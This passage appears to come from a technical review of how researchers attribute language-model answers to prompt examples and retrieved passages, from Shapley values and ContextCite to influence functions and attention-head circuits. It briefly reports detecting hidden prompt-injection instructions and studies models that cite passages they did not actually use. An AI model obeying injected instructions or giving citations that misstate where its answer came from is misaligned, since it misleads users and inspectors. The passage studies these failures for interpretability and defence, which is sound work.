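The four values add up to 2.9, the whole rise from −3.0 to −0.1, so no credit goes missing.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the demonstrations. Four demonstrations need only 16 runs, but twenty need over a million. Randl and colleagues instead sample subsets, with at most ten runs per document, and average many estimates drawn from the same runs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that the guarantees of Shapley values also depend on the model always giving the same output for the same input, whereas language models often choose their words partly at random. Measuring the probability of one fixed answer avoids most of this problem, but comparing newly generated answers does not.

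A Shapley value divides credit among the retrieved examples and doesn't predict the effect of deleting one. The mould line has a value of 1.0, but deleting it lowers the log-probability by only 0.1. An inspector who wants to know whether she can safely delete the line needs the 0.1 figure. If she wants to know whether the answer depended on complaints about musty rooms, she should delete both lines.

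### When the same fact appears twice

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much duplication matters in long documents such as company reports, where the text often repeats a figure from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark lists as evidence. For questions whose fact appeared at least twice in the model's input, they covered first the listed place and then every copy they had found. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers when they covered the listed place and 53% when they covered all the copies. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when they covered the listed place but not when they covered all the copies. They tested only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect is large and appeared in all four.

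An inspector who had covered only the listed place would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document. Covering every copy corrects that mistake but can't show which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues explain that no combination of removals can distinguish two passages that state the same fact. The inspector could change one copy so that the two disagree, but that would test how the model handles a conflict.

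### Fitting a model to random removals

A prompt full of documents can contain a hundred sentences, which is far too many for exact Shapley values and makes even leave-one-out slow. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead drops each sentence at random with probability one half, computes the probability p of the original answer given the remaining sentences, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score. The model is fitted with LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and it is why 32 repetitions were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

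The ContextCite paper tested its scores on question answering and news summaries, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. Using 32 removals to compute its scores, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on gradients or text similarity. It also beat scores based on the models' attention weights, which did nearly as well on Llama but badly on Phi.

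In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the system will retrieve. When such an attack had succeeded, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score of any sentence more than 95% of the time. This is the most useful result for an inspector, because she may need to read only one sentence of a long prompt to find the cause of a strange answer.

The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. Without the LASSO penalty, a linear model fitted to the log-probabilities of all sixteen subsets in the damp-room example would reproduce the Shapley values and predict that deleting the mould line lowers the log-probability by 1.0, ten times the true figure. Yuan and colleagues saw credit split the same way in real documents. When a copy was present, the listed passage received about a third of its usual ContextCite score, and its average rank fell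 from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally does. An inspector should therefore add up the scores of near-duplicates before deciding that a source didn't matter.

### The same question about training data

If the developer had instead fine-tuned the model on the fifty thousand sentences, the equivalent of leave-one-out would be to remove one sentence, fine-tune the original model again on the rest and compare the probability of "bar". Retraining is the reference test for claims about a training example's effect. Scoring every sentence this way would take fifty thousand training runs. Averaging out chance variation would take more, because removing a sentence also changes which sentences the program groups together at each training step.

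ContextCite's design comes from research that relates a model's behavior to random subsets of its training data. Testing 32 removals from a prompt takes 32 passes through the model, whereas doing the same with training data by retraining takes 32 training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test case t, such as the query with its answer, the usual formula, with the sign convention in *DETAIL*, is

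I(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss at the end of training. Each gradient ∇L lists, for every trained weight, how the loss on that example would change if the weight moved slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. If the two gradients point the same way, more training on z would also lower the loss on t. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less weight to directions in which moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

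This is an approximation even when computed exactly. It treats removing an example as a tiny change to a model that has reached a minimum of its loss, whereas fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data. It also ignores the order in which the model saw the examples. H is far too big to compute for a language model. With 4 billion weights it would have 16 billion billion entries, and even one rank-16 LoRA addition with 128,000 numbers would need about 16 billion. Practical methods therefore replace H with something much simpler, or compress the gradients, and they still need a gradient for each training example they score. *DETAIL* adds that influence values become fragile when a model has many more weights than examples, as it nearly always does in fine-tuning. To check the estimates, an inspector has to retrain on at least some altered files, although the estimates were meant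 to avoid retraining.

### Influence functions for a prompt

No weights change during in-context learning, so the formula has nothing to work on unless something else plays the part of the weights. *DETAIL* supplies it by assuming that a transformer in effect trains a small learner while it processes the prompt. The assumed learner is a ridge regression. It predicts each label y as m(x)β, where m(x) is an activation that represents the demonstration x, and β is a list of numbers chosen to minimise

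[m(x)β − y]² + λ|β|²

over the demonstrations. The second term keeps β small. For a language model, m(x) comes from a middle layer, at the last token before the label. Because β has only a few thousand entries, the Hessian is small enough to invert exactly in seconds. Compressing the activations to 1,000 dimensions makes the calculation about ten times faster.

In the tests on language models, the experimenters replaced the labels with letters that had no prior meaning, so the models had to learn from the demonstrations. They first flipped 4 of 20 labels and ranked the demonstrations by score. *DETAIL* found the flipped ones much sooner than leave-one-out, which did little better than guessing, and took about a tenth of the time. In another test, they removed the ten least helpful demonstrations from sets of twenty. Vicuna-7B then classified 61% of film-review sentences correctly, compared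 with 47% when they removed ten at random. On news topics the difference was smaller, 41% compared with 38%.

These results show that the scores can identify bad demonstrations, but are weaker evidence of how the model used each one. The experimenters also used scores calculated from Vicuna's activations to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5, and accuracy was 17.9 points higher on average than with random choices. They count this as a strength, and it is one for improving prompts. But a score that transfers so well to another model probably reflects the example's quality, such as whether its label is right, at least as much as how a particular model used it.

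The assumption rests on a theory of simplified transformers, and it is uncertain how well that theory describes trained language models. If a model does not learn from its prompt in this way, the score still correctly describes the regression that the experimenter fitted to the model's activations, but it may be wrong about the model itself. Using meaningless labels also favours the method, because it excludes cases where the model combines the examples with what it learned in training.

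### What a rerun can settle

With a prompt, an inspector can check any of these estimates by removing the lines in question and rerunning the model. A twelve-line prompt needs thirteen runs for all the leave-one-out scores, and 66 more to remove every pair. She can also edit a line instead of deleting it, for example by changing "mould" to "lavender" and keeping the label. These checks take little compute, which makes them the clearest practical advantage of prompting over fine-tuning, and they work even if the prompt is hard to read.

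If she deletes the mould line from the stored collection instead of the prompt, the retriever will fetch the next-nearest sentence in its place, and she will be comparing two examples instead of testing one. Deleting it from the prompt changes the ratio of "bar" to "foo" lines from three-to-one to two-to-one. It also moves other lines closer to the start, which can matter because models are sensitive to the order of examples. Replacing the line with an unrelated sentence that has the same label and a similar length avoids some of these side effects.

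Even a careful deletion does not show which feature of the mould line the model responded to. If no deletion changes the answer, the model may not have needed any of the examples.

### Whether citations show what the model used

Many retrieval systems cite a source for each statement, which would make much of this testing unnecessary if the citations were faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was in the prompt, supports the statement, and helped cause it. A model that could already produce the answer without the retrieved documents can cite one that supports the answer but didn't help cause it. They call this post-rationalization. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful.

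They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite sources. They copied a few words from one of its answers into another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that measured how often the model would have cited each document anyway. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, that rate is 100%, which casts doubt on the 55%. For relevant but uncited documents it is zero, so that version of the test is sound. In that version, Qwen moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question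 sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, it correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the experimenters added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no better, and one was slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan also note that a model citing the altered passage could just be following its instruction to use the passages, since that passage does contain the words of the claim. They did not check how often this applies. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but it does not show where the answer itself came from.

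Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly. They changed a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the changed number must have come from the passages, and one with the original number must have come from the weights. By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from the weights. The rate rose with size among five Qwen2.5 models and was highest in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the answers from the weights still had a citation, although the edit had removed the number they gave from every passage. Answers from the passages had citations about as often, so a reader can infer almost nothing about where an answer came from by checking whether it has a citation.

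The rates depend on the edit. For the largest Qwen model, 8.5% of answers came from the weights when the false date was off by two to five years, and 17.6% when it was off by more than a century. A model that normally relies on its passages might still reject an absurd date. In about a quarter of its answers, the Qwen model gave the false date, stated the true one and objected to the source, which is the most useful response for an inspector.

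Abbas and colleagues then looked for ways to detect these answers without editing the passages. They measured each method by how often it would rank an answer from the weights as more suspicious than one from the passages, with 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out, by passage | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| ContextCite (one model only) | 0.51 |
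| Comparing the date's probability with and without the passages | 0.70 to 0.88 |

They say support checks fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is probably right in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because after the edit the cited passage contradicted the answer and the checker missed it. Their explanation for why removing a passage worked poorly is more convincing. Removal makes every possible date less certain, but it doesn't force a choice between the date in the passage and the memorized one.

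Even the best method mostly detects what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right date for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. If a system flagged answers on this basis, more than half of its flags would be wrong. Changing the date in the passage and asking the model again works better.

Results for stronger models are harder to interpret. On scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the highest score for relevant answers, 0.756, but only 0.417 for citation faithfulness. The automated tool RAGAs produced these scores by judging text, without intervening on the model. The low faithfulness score is a reason to check GPT-5.5's citations, but it can't show what caused its answers.

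van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause of the citation itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a document that answered the question or an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching to find what made the model open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence. Much depended on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, though a faithful citation ought to depend on it. They infer that the model can decide to cite by a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from short questions about single facts, and the patching used only one sentence pattern. But when they increased the output of the heads and MLPs involved by a fifth,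 the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers hardly changed.

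## How attention heads turn examples into an answer

Deleting a line from a prompt shows whether the answer depended on that line, but not how the model used it. Only attention heads can move information from the demonstrations to the query, so research on the mechanism has focused on which heads carry that information and in what form.

### Heads that copy

The first candidate was the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. If the current token is A, and an earlier A came just before B, the head attends to that B and makes B more probable as the next token. This takes two heads. One in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position that holds B also records that A preceded it. The induction head, in a later layer, finds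 the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token from that position.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the improvement shifted to the same time. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

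Literal copying can't label the damp room. The prompt ends with an arrow, and six of the twelve earlier arrows come before "foo" and six before "bar", so copying whatever followed the earlier arrows gives no basis for choosing between the two labels. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also match more loosely, so that the earlier A only has to resemble the current one.

They also used an unusual measure of in-context learning, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the more common one, accuracy on a task shown by ten demonstrations. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task, in twelve models of up to 7 billion weights. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend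 to score fairly high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with over a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as they did with random heads disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads reduced accuracy far more. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training and change later, which helps explain why earlier studies had credited induction heads with in-context learning.

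Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by changing the training data. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text, and others, using the same amount of computation, on text mixed with short random strings that repeat. The repeats made induction heads appear earlier in the two smaller sizes but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with demonstrations. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of simple word tasks. It also depended more on its induction heads. Removing the top 2% in each layer lowered its score by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when random heads were removed. For the model trained on forward repeats, the drops were 14.5% and 2.6%.

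These results seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so they may have removed some that also carry function vectors. Their measurements are also noisy. In the smallest model trained on ordinary text, removing random heads raised the score by 17%. Still, the results give inspectors a reason for caution, because a head that visibly copies on a test string may contribute little to the answer they want to explain.

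### A task held in one vector

The second line of work found that a model can compress its demonstrations into a single activation. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They saved the activation at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query without demonstrations and replaced the activation at its arrow with the saved one. This kept 80–90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations, while the bare query gave only 10–20%. They tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models of up to 30 billion weights.

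The task vector can override the prompt. When LLaMA was given demonstrations of "give the next letter" but the task vector for "change to upper case", it changed the letter to upper case 77% of the time. Hendel and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors by listing the words each one made most probable. For French-to-English translation, the top ten included "English", but also "Mason", "gram" and "immer". Someone who already knew the task could pick out "English", but it is less clear that anyone could identify an unknown task from such a list.

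*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reached a similar result by adding together the outputs of a small number of attention heads. Adding this sum to the residual stream in an early or middle layer makes the model perform the task, but adding it in the last layers has almost no effect. The paper concludes that such a vector refers to a function the model can carry out, and does more than make certain words more likely.

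Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how each demonstration contributes to the function vector, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. They restricted attention so that the last position could use only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector, v_i. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum, w_1 v_1 + … + w_n v_n, which accounted for at least 87.5% of its variation on average. When some demonstrations fitted two possible rules and others fitted only one, the function-vector heads attended more to those that fitted only one. Letting the demonstrations exchange information through attention increased this difference. An inspector can't use the weights to explain a single answer, though, because Wang and colleagues fitted one weight per position across a batch of prompts.

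A task vector is also only an approximation of what the demonstrations do. Two models can be equally accurate while giving quite different probabilities, so Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared the probabilities directly. Their measure is the average, over queries x, of

D_KL( P_icl(· | x) ‖ P_tv(· | x) )

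P_icl is the model's distribution over the possible labels with the demonstrations in the prompt, and P_tv is the distribution with the task vector instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Across four ways of extracting task vectors, a larger divergence went with lower accuracy. Kwon and colleagues raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods by computing a new vector for each query. This suggests that what the demonstrations contribute depends partly on the query, a dependence that a single fixed vector can't capture.

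### Tracing the foo/bar prompt

Task vectors show that a summary of the task reaches the last position, but they don't show how the model makes the summary or uses it to choose a label. Gao and Gao explain both steps for prompts like the foo/bar one. They describe a circuit, a set of model components that together produce a behavior, and trace it in the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

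They patched activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one place. They tested each set of heads on prompts they had not used to choose it, with random heads from the same layers as controls. They report effects as changes in the margin, measured in nats (natural-log units). Raising the margin by one nat multiplies the ratio of the correct label's probability to the wrong one's by about 2.7. On one set of prompts with twelve demonstrations and invented labels, Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 0.68 nats, so it gave the correct label about twice the probability of the wrong one.

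#### Storing each sentence's class at its label

To use a demonstration, the model needs both its label and the class of its sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) had proposed that label words gather information from their demonstrations in the early layers, and that deeper layers extract it from there. Gao and Gao's experiments separate the label from the class. Attention heads select tokens by their keys and copy their values, so if a label token's keys hold the class and its values hold the label, a head can search by class and copy the label.

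Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats. Patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that drop. In the eight heads that read the labels most sharply, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56.

They then kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that, for instance, "foo" followed a complaint. On prompts with six demonstrations, this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time the effect came through the keys. Patching them in the same eight heads lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10. As a control, substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The model may store more about each sentence, but in these tests only the class affected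 the answer.

About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23, which Gao and Gao call writer heads, copy the class from the sentence to the label. Together the top twenty accounted for 64–92% of the effect, and no single head accounted for more than 5%. The evidence that particular heads are writers is weak, because knocking out six named ones had no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

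The model can store only distinctions that it already represents. It did not learn rules about the third letter of a word, digits, or word parity, however many demonstrations it was given. A person reading those demonstrations might well work out the rule and expect the model to follow it. When Gao and Gao added the missing class by hand at both the label tokens and the query, accuracy on word parity rose from 50% to 71%. Probing the model's activations could therefore warn an inspector about a failure that she would not expect from reading a clear prompt.

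#### A repeated label opens the read

Most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Qwen3-4B mostly avoids this by copying only once a label has repeated. It gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

Attention proportions must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend somewhere. These heads put their spare attention on the first position in the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. In early layers, sixteen heads detect repeated labels, and later heads combine their output into a signal at the query. Gao and Gao call this signal the gate. It is a direction in the residual stream that makes the heads that read labels attend less to the sink.

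They tested the gate on prompts in which no label repeated, after knocking out the sixteen detectors. Adding the gate signal at its natural strength raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed the signal from the queries of twenty label-reading heads but left it everywhere else, the margin rose by 0.43 nats. Removing a random direction from those queries instead left the rise at 0.58. So the route they describe carries about a quarter of the gate's effect, or a third when the signal is doubled, and the rest takes routes they haven't identified.

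The origin of the gate is also only partly clear. The signal measured +18.3 on prompts with repeated labels and about −21 on matching prompts without repeats. Knocking out the sixteen detectors lowered the signal on repeated-label prompts to −0.3, removing roughly half the difference, while knocking out random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half. In SmolLM3 and Llama, knocking out the detectors moved the signal in the expected direction, but the margin did not change with it as it had in Qwen.

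They have better evidence for why a gate develops, from very small transformers they trained from scratch on an artificial version of the task. None of six models developed a gate when copying a demonstrated label was also correct on prompts without repeats, but when copying was always wrong on those prompts, all four models that learned the task developed one.

#### Matching the query and copying a label

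The answer at the final arrow depends on the class of the query sentence. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of the information about that class. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching only these two heads from the changed prompt lowered it by 0.53. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05. In the other two models, this information comes from more heads.

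About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the class stored at each label, and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these reader heads. They resemble the looser induction heads that Olsson and colleagues proposed, and they match the class of a sentence, whereas an ordinary induction head matches a token. For the query about the damp room, they attend mostly to the labels of complaints, which are all "bar".

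Knocking out twenty reader heads together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while knocking out twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. When the labels were rare words, changing a demonstration's class lowered the margin by 1.80 nats, and patching only the outputs of the twenty reader heads accounted for 1.08 nats of that drop. Later attention heads and MLPs process about two-thirds of what the reader heads contribute, and the rest affects the label probabilities directly. Twenty reader heads accounted for the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama.

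#### Countering the most recent label

The reader heads favor labels near the end of the prompt. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against whichever label came last. Knocking them out raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, and left the model favoring the last label. So the brakes make the model less confident in the right answer on average, but less dependent on the order of the demonstrations.

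They only partly succeed. Reordering the twelve demonstrations changed the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts, though the average margin stayed the same. This partly explains the order effects that experimenters found by shuffling examples. The direction of the remaining error depends on how two large groups of heads balance on a given prompt, which nobody could judge by reading the prompt.

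### A formula for the matching labels

Gao and Gao also wrote down how much attention a reader head should pay to the labels that match the query. To turn its scores into proportions, a head raises e to each score and divides by the total. Suppose all matching labels get one score and all non-matching labels another. The proportion of the head's attention that goes to matching labels is then

m = n_m e^L / [ n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink) ]

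- N is the number of labels in the demonstrations, and n_m is the number whose class matches the query.
- L is the score of a matching label. Only differences between scores matter, so the non-matching labels can have a score of 0, and each then adds e⁰ = 1 to the total.
- L_sink is the score of the first position, the attention sink.
- n_rest is the combined contribution of all other positions.

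L, L_sink and n_rest are constants that Gao and Gao fit for each head. The last two enter the formula only through the sum n_rest + e^(L_sink), so the data can't determine them separately.

The foo/bar prompt has N = 12 and n_m = 6. For illustration, let L = 2, L_sink = 3 and n_rest = 10. The matching labels contribute 6 × 7.39 = 44.3 to a total of 44.3 + 6 + 10 + 20.1 = 80.4, so the head puts 55% of its attention on them. Now suppose the gate closes and the sink's score rises by 3.25, the shift Gao and Gao measured in one reader head when they added the gate signal. The sink then contributes 518 instead of 20.1, and the share of attention on matching labels drops to 8%.

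The formula follows directly from how attention works if the scores are as uniform as it assumes. Gao and Gao tested whether one set of constants describes a head across different prompts. They fitted the constants on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured proportion for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads that attended noticeably to labels, and for 124 of 125 in Llama. This result is modest because each head had two adjustable quantities and only four values of n_m to match. A better test used prompts with one demonstration per class, which were not used in the fitting. The median error on those prompts was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

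The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a median error of 0.07 as the limit for success, and got 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. In the example above, going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen should raise the proportion from 55% to 63%, but real heads hardly change. One put 18% of its attention on six matching labels and 19% on nine. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so adding more leaves less for each. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why. An inspector could use the formula to check a head on prompts of the length she fitted it to, but would have to refit it for longer ones.

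### When the labels already mean something

Arbitrary labels make the circuit easy to study, but most developers would use words like "positive" and "negative". To separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the labels' meanings, Gao and Gao ran each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with the labels swapped. Both times, they counted the label that matched the demonstrations as correct. Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 nats with swapped ones.

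The demonstrations and the word meanings favor the same answer when the labels are natural and opposite answers when the labels are exchanged. Half the sum of the two margins, 2.87 nats, therefore measures the effect of the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, measures the effect of word meaning. The two effects were also similar in size in SmolLM3 and Llama. This similarity explains why models of this size show so little preference between the answers when the labels are exchanged.

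The balance shifts with size. These are the results for four base models in the Qwen3 family, in nats:

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
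| Word meaning held down by brakes | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. All four models have reader heads, brakes and a working gate, so the larger ones did not need a new component to start following exchanged labels. Gao and Gao point out that the brakes on word meaning grow along with the exchanged-label margin. This suggests that the brakes may help the larger models follow exchanged labels, but many things increase with size, and we can't tell from four models in one family which of them is responsible.

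The circuit accounts only for the demonstrations' effect on the answer. The effect of word meaning depends much more on the MLPs, most of which Gao and Gao did not trace. For a prompt with ordinary labels, their account leaves out nearly half of what favors the answer, the part that comes from the model's earlier training.

### How many heads the account needs

To test whether they had found the whole circuit, Gao and Gao kept only their named heads active at the query and replaced every other head's output with its output on a similar prompt. They left the label tokens untouched, so the experiment tested how the model reads stored information, not how it stores it. A first set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin on prompts with invented labels. The named heads did much worse when the labels were natural words, and Qwen lost about three-quarters of the part of the margin that follows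 the demonstrations. Gao and Gao searched for the missing heads and added 110 more.

The final Qwen set of 189 heads, about one in six of the model's heads, is enough to produce the behavior. With natural labels, it kept all but 0.16 of the 2.87 nats that follow the demonstrations, while a random set of the same size lost all of them. With invented labels, it was more confident than the full model, exceeding its margin by 0.89 or 1.26 nats depending on the kind of label. So the heads outside the set must on balance reduce the margin for the right answer.

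The result depends heavily on what replaces the other heads. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text as the replacement, their named heads did no better than random ones. An early version of the test also mixed up pairs of labels, which shifted some results by as much as a nat before they found the error. An inspector who repeated the test with a different but reasonable-looking replacement could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the same heads.

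No single head in the set is necessary. Knocking out one head in Qwen caused a loss of at most 0.14 nats, and no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a large margin needs many heads. When Gao and Gao knocked out seventeen of the twenty reader heads, the margin on rare-word labels fell by 0.89 nats, and amplifying the remaining three fourfold recovered less than half of that. The seventeen evidently add information that the three lack, as well as strength.

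Other behaviors are concentrated in fewer heads. Liu patched heads one at a time in Pythia-1B to find what makes the model repeat a label that all its demonstrations share. Four of the model's 128 heads accounted for most of the effect, though here too, removing any one of them did not stop the behavior. In both cases, an inspector who removed heads one at a time, as she might remove lines from a prompt, would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

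### One task, several mechanisms

Gao and Gao's figures are averages over dozens or hundreds of prompts. An average describes an individual answer well only if the model processes those prompts similarly, and research on other tasks suggests that it may not always do so.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed how a standard test can make two mechanisms look like one. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and scored each by how much of the model's behavior it reproduced on its own, where 1 means all of it. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task and 0.12 on addition. When they pooled the two kinds of question and searched again, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on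 the box task.

They then varied four single tasks, for example by using active or passive sentences, or by asking about the first or eighth object in a list. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one variant uses everything the other does and something more.

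Different-looking circuits are not enough to show that a model uses different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The search method had apparently chosen arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, their tests did detect the difference.

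The two results are fairly consistent. Rai and colleagues relied mainly on whether a circuit still worked on another variant, which is the kind of test Makou and colleagues recommend. Their four tasks also included copying a repeated sequence, on which all nine pairs worked in both directions. Some tasks seem to have one mechanism and others several, so an inspector has to test which kind of task she has.

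None of these experiments used foo/bar prompts, but Gao and Gao's own results suggest the same thing. When they changed only the label words, from invented ones to natural ones, 110 heads that had barely mattered before became important. The added heads did the same kinds of job as the original ones, so this looks more like one mechanism whose heads vary than two separate mechanisms. Even so, a list of heads made with one pair of labels can be badly incomplete for another.

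Other kinds of in-context learning may work differently. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies abstract patterns in which the third item of each example repeats either the first or the second. Given two new items and no examples, the model followed the first pattern 1% of the time and the second 8%. Patching in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples raised these figures to 56% and 73%, and the examples in that prompt determined which pattern the model followed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Some estimate a sequence's statistics from the context alone, which also works on unfamiliar sequences. Others identify a process seen in training, which takes fewer examples. The same prompt could in principle trigger either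 kind, and a person reading the examples could not tell which.

### What the circuit adds for an inspector

Gao and Gao explain how a model gets from twelve labelled sentences to "bar", which reading and deletion can't show. Their explanation has little to do with the prompt being readable, because they needed the model's weights, its internal activations and many prompts built for the purpose. A customer who can only send text to a commercial model can read her own prompt but can't repeat any of these experiments. The explanation also covers only short sentences with one-token labels, two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, in models of at most 8 billion weights, which leaves out most of what people ask of current models.

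Within that range, it could help when the pleasant sentences all mention food. An inspector who thinks of the dreadful meal can simply test it. If she doesn't, she could still compare the class the model stores at each label token with directions for mood and food that she had measured on other prompts. She could then notice that the model had stored food instead of mood before anyone met a strange answer. Reading the prompt can't show which class the model stored, but so far Gao and Gao have looked only for classes they had built into the prompts. She would also need a direction for food, so she would still have to suspect something like it.

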